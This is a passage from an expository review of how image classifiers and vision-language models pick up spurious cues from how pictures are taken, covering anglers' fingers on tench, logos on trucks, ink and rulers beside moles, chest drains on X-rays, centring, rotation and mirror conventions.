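A cue's usefulness also depends on what the model has to predict. When a model is trained to predict category labels, a cue lowers the loss only if it helps separate the labels. Other tasks have different requirements, and Chen, Luo and Li (2020) compared some of them on the same pictures in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*.

One of these tasks is to match two crops of the same picture and tell them apart from crops of other pictures. SimCLR, one of the encoders in Kauffmann and colleagues' fish experiment, learns this way. It can use anything that both crops share and most other pictures lack, so an angler's jacket may work as well as the fish. Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 pixels across and enlarged the other from 20 to 80. They checked how well a simple classifier could read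 small digits from each encoder's output. After training with labels, accuracy stayed at 99% as the other digit grew. With SimCLR, which could match the crops using the large digit alone, accuracy fell from about 98% to either 40% or 20%, depending on a setting. An untrained network scored 17%.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that a contrastive encoder has learned any particular feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any feature, one encoder can ignore it and another can distinguish it, and both can reach the lowest possible loss. What the encoder learns depends heavily on the comparison pictures. If they all contain the same shape, the encoder has to use something else, such as colour. By the same logic, an encoder that had to tell one angler's photo from another's couldn't rely only on the presence of an angler.

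For CLIP-style models, a cue is useful if it corresponds to something in the text beside the picture. A caption such as "Dad with his first tench" makes the man's face and the fish useful, but not the reeds, which it doesn't mention. This fits Kauffmann and colleagues' finding that CLIP relied on faces in fish photographs and SimCLR on bodies. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects CLIP with the same kind of suppression, because CLIP can give very similar numbers to pictures with different content. That observation was made on a finished model and is weaker evidence than the experiment with the digits.

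Generative models differ again because they have to account for the whole picture. Chen and colleagues added a random number to each picture of a digit and gave both crops the same number. A few bits were enough to stop the matching method from learning the digits. The number had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. Such a model is less likely to fail to learn the fish, but it also has to reproduce the hands in the pictures. BigGAN's tench have many pink fingers, as one would expect from a generator that learned both the fish and the hands imperfectly.

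### When context is knowledge

None of this is obviously a fault. People do hold tench, and someone who sees a blurred shape in an angler's hands will reasonably guess that it is a fish. Hermann and colleagues note that when two features occur together, even the best possible classifier will make some use of the less reliable one. Carter and colleagues describe their scattered pixels as valid statistical patterns of the benchmark. Luccioni and Rolnick accept that some contextual bias is inevitable, since butterflies are easier to photograph near the ground than at the top of a tree, but they consider the bias in the fish pictures avoidable.

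The best reply is that a likelihood ratio holds only for a particular source of pictures. Suppose a marine survey used a classifier trained on the wildlife pictures above, but divers appeared equally often beside every kind of animal in the survey's pictures. A person in the picture would then be no evidence of which animal it showed, but the classifier could still multiply the odds of a trophy fish by 11. On this view, relying on context becomes an error when the link between context and class changes between training and use.

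An experiment in *Gradient Starvation* can be used to check this criterion. The researchers trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape alone could not give more than 75% accuracy in the long run. They also coloured the digits red or green. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, so it was a better guide than shape, and a network had good statistical reason to use it. An ordinary network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data. When the researchers reversed the link so that colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell to 23.7%. The network and the cue were the same, so the changed link accounts for the failure.

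In the same experiment, learning the cue did not by itself cause the failure. A second network, trained with the penalty on large scores, also learned the colours. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%. With the digits restored, the second network scored 68.4%, because it had also learned the shapes and its predictions from the colours were less confident. The researchers had used the reversed pictures to tune this network, so its score shows what is possible rather than what to expect. The paper compares the ordinary network to someone who studies a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm, but a reader who learns nothing else can't play a new game.

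The criterion misses some errors because an average can hide people for whom the cue was always wrong. In CelebA, most blond people are women, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures. A network trained to recognise hair colour was right on 94.6% of test pictures from the same source, but on only 40.4% of those in the group where it did worst.

A cue can even lower average accuracy. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pictures such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. The networks relied mostly on broad, gradual changes in brightness and colour, which can come from shading or the camera, although fine detail predicted the labels better. When the researchers removed the broadest patterns from both the training and test pictures, accuracy rose by up to 10%, even though both sets came from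 the same source. On CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

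## What people put in the frame: trophy fish, hunters, rulers and pen marks

Anglers who land a good fish like to be photographed with it, holding it level in both hands with its side to the camera. Hunters pose beside the animals they have shot. These pictures record who caught or shot the animal, so a web search for pictures of the species also turns up pictures with people in them.

Luccioni and Rolnick's experts noted whether people appeared in each wild-animal picture they reviewed. People appear in 1.0% of ImageNet's bird pictures, 6.3% of its mammal pictures and 24.6% of its fish pictures. Most of the people in the fish pictures are in the five categories of trophy fish that anglers show off, such as tench and sturgeon, where 61.6% of pictures include people. In the other eleven fish categories, which include goldfish, lionfish and three sharks, only about 8% do, hardly more than for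 mammals.

Some pictures of the hartebeest, a large African antelope, show a dead animal with the people who shot it. Luccioni and Rolnick give no separate count for hartebeest, but the low figure for all mammals suggests that most mammal categories contain few such pictures. Pictures of other animals reflect where people usually see them. Many of the jellyfish seem to be in aquariums, and many of the cranes and macaws seem to be in zoos or to be pets.

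### Finding the fingers

Brendel and Bethge found the fingers with BagNet, a classifier they designed to be easy to inspect. In an ordinary deep network, the effect of one part of a picture depends on the other parts, so it is hard to tell how much a hand contributed to the answer. BagNet avoids this by scoring small squares of the picture separately. In the most accurate version, each square is 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

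The network turns each square into 2,048 numbers and uses them to give the square a score for every category. The picture's score for a category *c* is the average over its *n* squares:

*S*<sub>c</sub> = (*s*<sub>c,1</sub> + *s*<sub>c,2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>c,n</sub>) / *n*

A last step converts these averages into probabilities. A square's position in the picture and the squares next to it don't affect the result, so five loose wheels count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an actual bicycle does.

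BagNet still had the right category among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet's test pictures. To see what it had learned, Brendel and Bethge ran it on the validation pictures and collected the squares that scored highest for a category. The highest-scoring squares for tench often showed the fingers.

They also collected the highest-scoring squares from pictures of other categories, since these can lead to mistakes. BagNet's main evidence for a book jacket, for example, was lettering, which it confused with lettering on T-shirts and websites. Its main evidence for "groom" was the place where a suit meets a neck, which also appears in many pictures of men who aren't grooms.

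BagNet was likely to rely on something like fingers because each square it scores covers only about 2% of the picture. That is enough for a fingertip but not for a fish held across someone's chest, so BagNet could not use the outline of the whole fish as evidence. Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks work in a similar way. When they masked the parts of a picture that BagNet had scored highest, four standard networks also became less confident in their answers, although the deeper and more accurate ones were less affected. This test wasn't specific to tench, so it doesn't show that those networks recognised the fish by the fingers.

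The image generator BigGAN also put people in its pictures of tench, and AI Weirdness noted that they were much more distinct than the fish. Its pictures for "microphone" had dramatic stage lighting and human figures, and many contained nothing that resembled a microphone. Janelle Shane attributes this to the microphone taking up very little of many training pictures. A generator's output is good evidence of what photographers put in the frame, but it doesn't show which part of a picture a classifier would use.

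### Matching fish by the people holding them

Brendel and Bethge's method needs a score for "tench" that can be divided among the parts of a picture. Image encoders trained without category labels have no such score. Kauffmann and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, traced similarity instead. With Φ(*x*) standing for the encoder's list of numbers for a picture *x*, they multiplied the matching numbers in two pictures' lists and added up the results:

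similarity(*x*, *x*′) = Φ<sub>1</sub>(*x*)Φ<sub>1</sub>(*x*′) + Φ<sub>2</sub>(*x*)Φ<sub>2</sub>(*x*′) + …

For each picture, their method, BiLRP, takes each number in the list and works backwards through the network, dividing the number among the picture's regions according to how much each contributed. It then multiplies the two pictures' contributions and adds up the products over the whole list, which gives a value for every pair of regions, one from each picture. If most of the total comes from pairs that join one man's face to another's, the encoder treats the pictures as similar because of the faces, and the researcher can find this out without suspecting it beforehand.

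Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched fish photographs by the people in them. In a selection of coho salmon pictures, the fish classifiers they built on these encoders also relied on the person. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's labels relied on the salmon and little on the person holding it. This doesn't fit well with BagNet's reliance on fingers, but BagNet, unlike this network, couldn't process a whole fish at once.

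The drops in accuracy on the reweighted pictures with people, 3.6 points with SimCLR and 7.5 with BarlowTwins, call for cautious interpretation. The reweighting capped each category at the equivalent of ten pictures, so the test amounted to at most 160 pictures and SimCLR's drop to about six. SimCLR also did just as badly on pictures without people (78.4%). It may have missed trophy fish without an angler as a cue, or those pictures may have been harder. BarlowTwins scored 81.1% without people and 75.6% with them, a gap that is hard to explain by the difficulty of the pictures.

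The kinds of mistakes are better evidence than their number. In more than 70% of its errors, each encoder put the fish into one of the six categories where people are most common, compared with the 37.5% expected if errors had fallen evenly across all sixteen. Several of those six are long, silvery or greenish fish that are easy to confuse, so the network trained on labels, at 55.4%, is a fairer comparison. The remaining difference is what we would expect if the encoders represented the angler well and the fish badly.

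Kauffmann and colleagues got a cleaner result with trucks. Some of ImageNet's garbage-truck pictures have a small logo in the lower left corner that looks like a copyright tag. With CLIP, the similarity between two such pictures came largely from the logos, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the trucks. The researchers then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test pictures from ImageNet's eight truck categories. They changed nothing else in the pictures, so any change in the answers had to come from the logo.

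| Encoder or network | Original pictures | Logo added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP fell from first place to second, behind the network trained on labels. "Garbage truck" was now the wrong label in 55.1% of its errors, compared with less than 15% for the others. When the researchers removed the ten parts of an early layer that responded most to text, its accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%.

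Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such cues come less from the data than from the way an encoder learns. The truck results partly support this conclusion, because the same logos affected only one encoder. But CLIP was also trained on different pictures, with captions from the web, so the encoders differ in both data and method. The fish errors required both an encoder that represented people strongly and labelled pictures in which people appeared with certain fish.

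### Writing on X-rays

Medical staff add things to the frame too. They put letters on X-rays, draw on skin, lay rulers beside moles and insert tubes. Many of these marks and objects are there because someone has already suspected or diagnosed a disease. They can predict the diagnosis well in a hospital's archive but may be no help with a patient nobody has examined yet.

Kauffmann and colleagues recreated a problem from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers had few X-rays of infected patients and combined them with older collections. They took 2,597 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and added 535 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which were positive for COVID-19. They trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images.

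The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall. It made no mistakes on the NIH test pictures, but it reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative pictures from GitHub (40%). BiLRP traced the similarity between positive pictures to writing on the X-rays. The classifier also used writing as evidence against the disease, mostly in the upper right corner, where the NIH pictures had it. Negative pictures from GitHub had different marks, so they lacked the writing that usually indicated a negative.

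### Pen marks and rulers beside moles

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with a violet pen before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether such marks affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held to the skin.

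The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas and 107 benign, first without ink and then with it. They compared each mole with itself, so differences between moles couldn't explain the result. They also cropped the ink out of the marked pictures by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported. AUC is the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign mole, and guessing gives 0.5.

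| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms but lowered the AUC only slightly. It raised the scores in general, pushing many benign moles above the fixed threshold at which the network reports a melanoma. The network still ranked most melanomas above most benign moles, and because AUC measures only this ranking, testing AUC alone would have missed most of the harm.

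The cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Because it also changed how much skin was visible and how large the mole appeared, only the comparison between marked and unmarked pictures isolates the effect of the ink.

That comparison shows that ink raises the score, but not why. The study suggests that marks may have been common in the melanoma pictures used for training, which is plausible. Another possibility is that the network responded to the ink's colour, because bluish areas within a mole are a recognised warning sign.

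Rulers can have an even larger effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network misclassified 13 of the moles as melanomas. Four of the six bars raised that number to between 60 and all 107. Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly, in one case to 0.520, barely better than guessing.

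The other two bars caused no significant increase in false alarms, so the network was responding to the look of particular bars rather than treating every ruler as a sign of melanoma. Perhaps some of those bars were more common beside melanomas in its training pictures, or perhaps they were unlike anything in those pictures.

Heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an answer, are weaker evidence. *CAMEO* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing skin conditions, reports that heat maps for HAM10000, a widely used collection of dermoscopic pictures, consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. It adds that the technique used to make the maps responds strongly to any sharp, high-contrast edge. The highlighted ruler might therefore reflect the technique more than the classifier. The developers blanked out the top right part of the heat maps because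 they used the maps to generate more training pictures and would otherwise have copied the ruler into them.

*CAMEO* also describes a more direct test. Bissoto and colleagues removed the moles from the pictures, and classifiers stayed accurate. *CAMEO* lists rulers, ink, hair and the picture's borders as the evidence that remained. The surrounding skin may also have helped, since older and sun-damaged skin carries a higher risk of some cancers.

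Counting how often each mark appears with each diagnosis would settle the matter. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) provides data for such a count. Annotators went through every picture in ISIC 2019, another dermoscopic collection, and outlined the ink marks by hand. The marks were black, purple, green, red or blue, and some lay on the mole itself, where cropping can't remove them.

### Chest drains

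A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Patients often have further X-rays while the drain is in place, so a hospital's archive contains many X-rays showing a pneumothorax that doctors have already found and treated.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found that 80% contained one.

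The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were right, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The overall score mostly reflected patients with drains, who were already being treated. A treated pneumothorax is usually harmless but an untreated one can kill, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a warning.

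This compares different patients, unlike the ink experiment, which used the same mole twice. Patients with drains might have had larger pneumothoraces that were easier to see. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, found evidence against this, although in a different selection of X-rays. They divided 2,379 pneumothoraces into four groups by size. Tubes were present in 76.8% of the smallest group and 70.9% of the largest, so the treated cases were not larger on the whole.

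Tubes appeared in only 11.2% of their 2,379 pictures without a pneumothorax. A rule that labeled a picture "pneumothorax" whenever it contained a tube, ignoring the lungs, would have been right about 81% of the time, with an AUC of about 0.81. The eight image encoders that Li and colleagues tested reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 with a simple classifier on top, so they must have used something besides the tube. But a model can have a good average and still do poorly on patients without a tube. After comparing small pneumothoraces with and without tubes, Li and colleagues concluded that the models did use tubes as a shortcut.

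A tube helps much less when the task is to outline the trapped air. The encoders' overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.22 and 0.43, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for the heart. Part of this gap is due to the difficulty of the task, since even a network trained specifically for it reached only 0.48.

Models that learn from radiologists' reports show a similar pattern. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-style models without training them further. They checked whether each X-ray was a closer match to a short text naming the disease than to one reporting no findings. They ran one test in which all the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and another in which none did.

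Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better in images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure suited to rare conditions. CXR-CLIP was the exception, but that doesn't show it is robust. Its AUC for pneumothorax on another collection was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so it had little ability to lose when drains were absent. The models may have learned to connect drains with pneumothorax from reports, which often mention tubes, but the experiment didn't test that.

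*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a comparison of network designs across four chest X-ray collections. No design coped consistently with a change of collection, and the comparison attributed the failures mainly to the datasets. Kauffmann and colleagues put less weight on the data, but their claim is about which features an encoder picks up, whereas the comparison is about how well a finished classifier transfers to another hospital.

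Comparing accuracy with and without drains can reveal missed cases, but a shortcut should also raise false alarms. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined the networks' confidence directly and found that it was consistently higher for pneumothorax when a drain was present. This held in men and women, in different collections, and in patients with and without the disease. The result in patients without the disease is especially useful because the size of a pneumothorax can't explain it.

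The drains also helped to explain a performance difference that earlier researchers had found between male and female patients. In CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, the difference was significant with the natural mix of drains (*p* < 0.001), but not when the data were balanced by the presence of drains (*p* > 0.1). A small gap may remain, but *Slicing Through Bias* attributes a large part of the original one to the drain shortcut.

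## Where photographers stand: centring, viewpoint and left-right conventions

People who photograph an object usually put it in the middle of the frame, hold the camera level and choose an angle that makes the object easy to recognise. In 1981 the psychologists Stephen Palmer, Eleanor Rosch and Paul Chase called this preferred angle the canonical view. For many objects it is a three-quarter view, which shows the front, one side and a little of the top, and people name the object fastest from that angle.

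Some photographers' habits add an object to the picture, such as a hand or ruler. Framing instead makes the subject's position, size and angle predictable, so a model trains on few examples of any others.

### The subject in the middle

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) measured centring in ImageNet using the boxes annotators drew around the objects. The average object filled about half the picture, and few objects had their centres near a corner.

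They then tested whether models depend on this. They cut out each object, shrank it to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or top right corner of a background. The background was either the same photograph or one from another category, after a program had erased the object in it and filled the gap. This made twelve versions of the test, each with 50 pictures per ImageNet-1k category. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a network that got 85.9% of the original pictures right.

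| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

Moving the object to the corner lowered the score by 3 to 10 points, much less than shrinking it did. The background mattered more as the object got smaller. Swapping it lowered the score by 12 points for the largest centred objects and by 39 for the smallest. In one example, the network recognised a tench in the middle of the picture but labelled it "zucchini" when it was off-centre.

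Small objects are also harder for anyone to recognise because they have less detail. To see how much of the loss came from unfamiliarity, Fatima and colleagues further trained another network, ResNet-50, on equal numbers of all twelve versions. Its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of another background rose from 6.8% to 54.5%, almost equal to its accuracy in the centre (54.6%). Some of that gain may come from adapting to pasted rectangles, but lack of detail clearly wasn't the main problem.

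Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, reported a far larger effect. They found that objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, are concentrated in the middle of the picture. They also took 100 ImageNet pictures and slid each one until the object touched the edge, wrapping whatever left the frame round to the opposite side. Three standard networks that scored 71% to 75% on the ordinary test pictures scored 3% to 7% on the shifted ones.

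Szabó and Horváth blame the combination of centred photographs and the zeros that developers usually add around a picture. A convolutional network scans a picture with small filters, and the zeros give the filters values to process at the edge. A network trained only on centred objects has never processed an object next to those zeros. When the researchers replaced the zeros with pixels from the opposite edge and trained on the same centred photographs, accuracy on the shifted pictures was 65% to 68%, so centring did little harm without the zeros.

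The near-total collapse is hard to reconcile with *Corner Cases*, where ResNet-50, before its extra training, lost at most 9 points on objects in the corner. The smaller estimate is more reliable because Fatima and colleagues had 50,000 pictures for each version of their test, while Szabó and Horváth had 100. Shifting a picture so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge also scrambles the scene.

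CLIP-style models also do worse on objects away from the centre of a picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on photographs of a household object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The models had to choose between four descriptions, and the correct one named both the object and the furniture. OpenAI's larger CLIP model chose correctly 94.2% of the time when the object lay on the furniture, near the middle of the picture, and 76.7% when it was beside or underneath. A small model from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fell from 65.7% to 10.5%. This may be partly because an object under a table is harder to see, but the models also did worse off-centre when the researchers pasted single objects of a fixed size onto plain textures.

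These models divide a picture into patches, then combine them into one list of numbers. Information about off-centre objects seems to get lost late in this process. In the versions that Chew and colleagues examined, the numbers for individual patches still reflected an off-centre object, but the combined list often didn't.

Chew and colleagues got the idea from researchers who study human vision, who say people tend to look at the centre of pictures partly because photographers tend to put things there. They didn't test whether CLIP's centre bias came from photographers. It could have, because captions usually name the main subject, which is usually in the middle.

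### Familiar and unfamiliar angles

Early tests of viewpoint used computer graphics. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered detailed 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects, including a school bus and a traffic light. Google's Inception-v3 classifier was right 83% of the time on views common in ImageNet, but its median accuracy across the objects was 3% when they were in random poses.

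The random poses also varied the object's distance and position, so the 3% isn't due to rotation alone. But turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a right answer to a wrong one. The classifier did much better on ball-like objects, which look similar from every side. Training on the difficult poses helped little with new objects of the same categories.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) wanted real photographs for *ObjectNet* that were free of photographers' usual habits, so they told people how to take them. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose an object from a short list of things they might have at home. Their phone then displayed an assigned room (one of four), camera angle (one of three) and rotation (one of 50), with a box for lining up the object. The researchers showed workers no example photograph, because it might have led them to choose a typical-looking object.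 Nearly 6,000 people took 95,824 pictures, of which the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 categories.

The researchers tested six ImageNet-trained networks on ObjectNet, using the 113 categories the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures of those categories. People got about 95% right, according to a preliminary estimate. Extra training on ObjectNet pictures helped less than such training usually does with a new collection. One network's accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per category, and to only 50% with 64.

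The share of the drop due to each habit is less certain. Barbu and colleagues report gaps of 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles between the best and worst conditions. But they ranked the conditions from best to worst within each category before averaging, which produces a gap even if the conditions make no difference. With only about 160 pictures per category, or 40 per room, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 10 points between the best and worst rooms.

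ObjectNet's images still reflect some common habits. The objects are mostly centred, and *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that they are all indoor things that people can move.

A better test of rotation compares the same object in different poses with nothing else in the picture. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) did this with 3D models of 51 kinds of object. People and image classifiers chose between two names for each picture. Four of the five classifiers made no mistakes on upright objects, and the fifth made one. On rotated objects, the best classifier scored 70.1% (guessing would give 50%), while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%.

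The researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network got them wrong, which made the test harder for networks. On the rest, the best classifier still scored 82%, while people were nearly perfect. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude also did significantly worse on rotated objects, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. So by 2024 at least one general-purpose model could recognise objects in unusual poses about as well as people.

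### Which way is up

Models have had more trouble working out how far an object has been rotated than recognising the rotated object. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) turned 350 photographs by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked vision-language models to identify the rotation. People scored above 97% on the subset they were tested on. GPT-4o correctly identified the rotation of 99% of upright pictures and 93% of upside-down ones, but only 69% of those turned by 90 degrees and 19% of those turned by 270. The leading models of mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also could not reliably tell 90-degree rotations from 270-degree ones.

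Niu and colleagues suggest that the models default to answering "upright" because most of their training pictures were upright. High scores on upright pictures are therefore weak evidence that the models can recognise orientation. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 99% of upright pictures right but only 5% of upside-down ones, so it was probably guessing "upright" much of the time. Further training on rotated pictures taught a model to recognise upside-down ones, but whenever its accuracy rose on pictures rotated 90 degrees, it fell on those rotated 270 degrees, and vice versa.

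A lack of rotated photographs may not be the whole problem, because some image encoders do record the angle. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) took the encoders from four open models that fail at questions about orientation, and fitted simple formulas to predict a picture's angle from the encoder's output. The average error was under 3 degrees. However, they tested each formula on other rotations of the same picture they had fitted it to. The output therefore changes in an orderly way as a picture turns, but one formula might not work on a new picture.

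Newer tests show a similar divide. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve models averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether an object had been rotated. When they had to give the angle, at least 91.8% of each model's answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read text both before and after a rotation, but could almost never predict from the first picture what the second would show.

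Open models have even more trouble when the camera moves around a scene. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), none of 14 open-weight models scored above 31% at recognising a place from a new viewpoint, where guessing gives 25%. Larger models did better than smaller ones only when the viewpoint stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every place from the original viewpoint, and its accuracy from new viewpoints ranged from 15% to 75%, so not all models share this weakness.

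A few sideways photographs can also disrupt models that build a 3D scene from a set of pictures. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) turned three of every twelve photographs on their sides. They then scored five such models from 0 to 1 on how well they worked out where the cameras had been. Depth Anything 3's score fell by 0.36, while the score of VGGT-Ω, the most robust model, fell by 0.03.

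Standard tests had hidden this weakness because they skipped sideways photographs or turned them upright before testing. ETH3D, a collection researchers often use for such tests, contains 34 photographs stored sideways. The test code for Depth Anything 3 skips 33 of them, and the code for another model, MapAnything, turns all 34 upright.

### Left and right

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Visual Chirality* that a network can often detect when a photograph has been mirrored, even though mirrored photographs usually look normal. They trained it on Instagram pictures of people, each in its original form and flipped left to right.

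Whether this is possible depends on how common a picture and its mirror image are. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability of picture *x* among ordinary photographs and *D*(*x*′) that of its mirror image. If someone flips half of all pictures at random, the chance that *x* is in its original form is

*D*(*x*) / [*D*(*x*) + *D*(*x*′)]

If a photo and its mirror image are equally common, nobody can do better than guess which is the original, and the chance of being right is one half. This is the case for a bare hand, because left and right hands are about equally common. If the hand is holding a pencil, the guess can be better than chance because most people are right-handed.

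The network was right 92% of the time, but it partly relied on traces of file compression near the edges of the pictures. When the researchers used random sections of each picture instead, accuracy fell to 80%. Text was the strongest remaining cue, since it reads backwards in a mirror. A network trained and tested only on pictures without detectable text was still right 74% of the time.

To find the other cues, Lin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions the network relied on and grouped similar regions. The groups included shirt collars (which usually button on a consistent side), watches (which people typically wear on the left wrist) and phones held up to take a picture in a mirror. These conventions come more from clothing makers and the people in the pictures than from the photographer.

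Faces also contained cues to whether an image had been mirrored. A network trained on most of a collection of 70,000 portraits was right 81% of the time on the rest and 60% of the time on another collection. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as from right to left. Using gaze-measuring software, they found that more than two thirds of people looked towards the left. Lin and colleagues suggest that handedness explains the partings and eye dominance explains the gaze, but they call these explanations preliminary.

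This does not show that ordinary classifiers use such conventions, because Lin and colleagues trained their networks only to detect flipping. Developers often flip a classifier's training pictures at random to add variety, so a watch appears equally often on either side. This makes the classifier less likely to associate one side with a category, although it also trains it to treat backwards writing as normal.

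### How close, how still, what colour

Framing also differs with who is in the picture. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a person was labelled "male" or "female" from images with more and more of the picture removed. The labels reflect how other people perceived the person, and for COCO the researchers took them from the captions.

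The table gives the AUC for COCO, which measures how well the model ranked pictures labelled "female" above those labelled "male" (0.5 is guessing).

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.93 |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 0.75 |
| Picture with a rectangle covering the person | 0.71 |
| Pose only, with size and position made equal | 0.58 |
| Rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 0.58 |
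| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 0.58 |
| Position of the person's centre only | 0.52 |

The size of the person in the picture mattered more than their position. People labelled female took up 18% of the picture on average, and people labelled male took up 13%. The poses the model scored as most likely male were small and active, such as someone jumping or playing a sport, while those it scored as most likely female were larger and standing still. Meister and colleagues think sport also explains the colours, because many pictures of men show grassy fields and many pictures of women are close-ups.

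These cues are weak by themselves, but they aren't peculiar to COCO. A network trained only on COCO's rectangles scored 0.63 on OpenImages, another large collection. But both collections draw heavily on Flickr, so photographs from elsewhere might differ.

Covering the person in a picture doesn't hide their gender, because so much of the picture carries information about it. Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the pixels removed by a method meant to erase signs of gender were in the background. They did not test whether models trained for other tasks use these cues. A captioning program might use them, for example, to choose between "man" and "woman" for a distant figure on a playing field.

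### Training that relies on level cameras

Some training methods use framing habits to produce labels automatically. In rotation prediction, which Spyros Gidaris and colleagues introduced in 2018, a program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a network learns to identify the turn. The program's record of each turn serves as the label. The network learns regularities such as heads being above feet and wheels being under cars, and developers can then use it as an image encoder for other tasks.

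Training a network to predict how a picture has been rotated works because gravity keeps most things the same way up and photographers hold their cameras level. If they held them at random angles, each picture would be equally common in all four positions, and no network could be right more than 25% of the time. A network can learn just as little from pictures without a clear top. Niu and colleagues had to leave such pictures, including plain tabletops seen from above, out of *RotBench*.

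Developers rely on centring too. They commonly test a classifier on a square cropped from the middle of each picture, which seldom loses the subject because the photographer put it there. Cropping also hides a model's weakness at the edges, because it removes them from the test.

Another method trains a network to work out the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. Its inventors hoped that the network would learn how objects and scenes fit together. Lin and colleagues recount that the network could instead find the answer from chromatic aberration, the slight colour fringes that a camera lens produces.

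## Cameras and file formats as hidden cues

Lenses produce colour fringes that most viewers never notice, and the camera's settings and the software that saved the file leave other faint marks in the pixels. Photographers choose equipment and settings to suit the subject, so these marks can become linked to a category, just as fingers became linked to the tench.

### Marks of the lens

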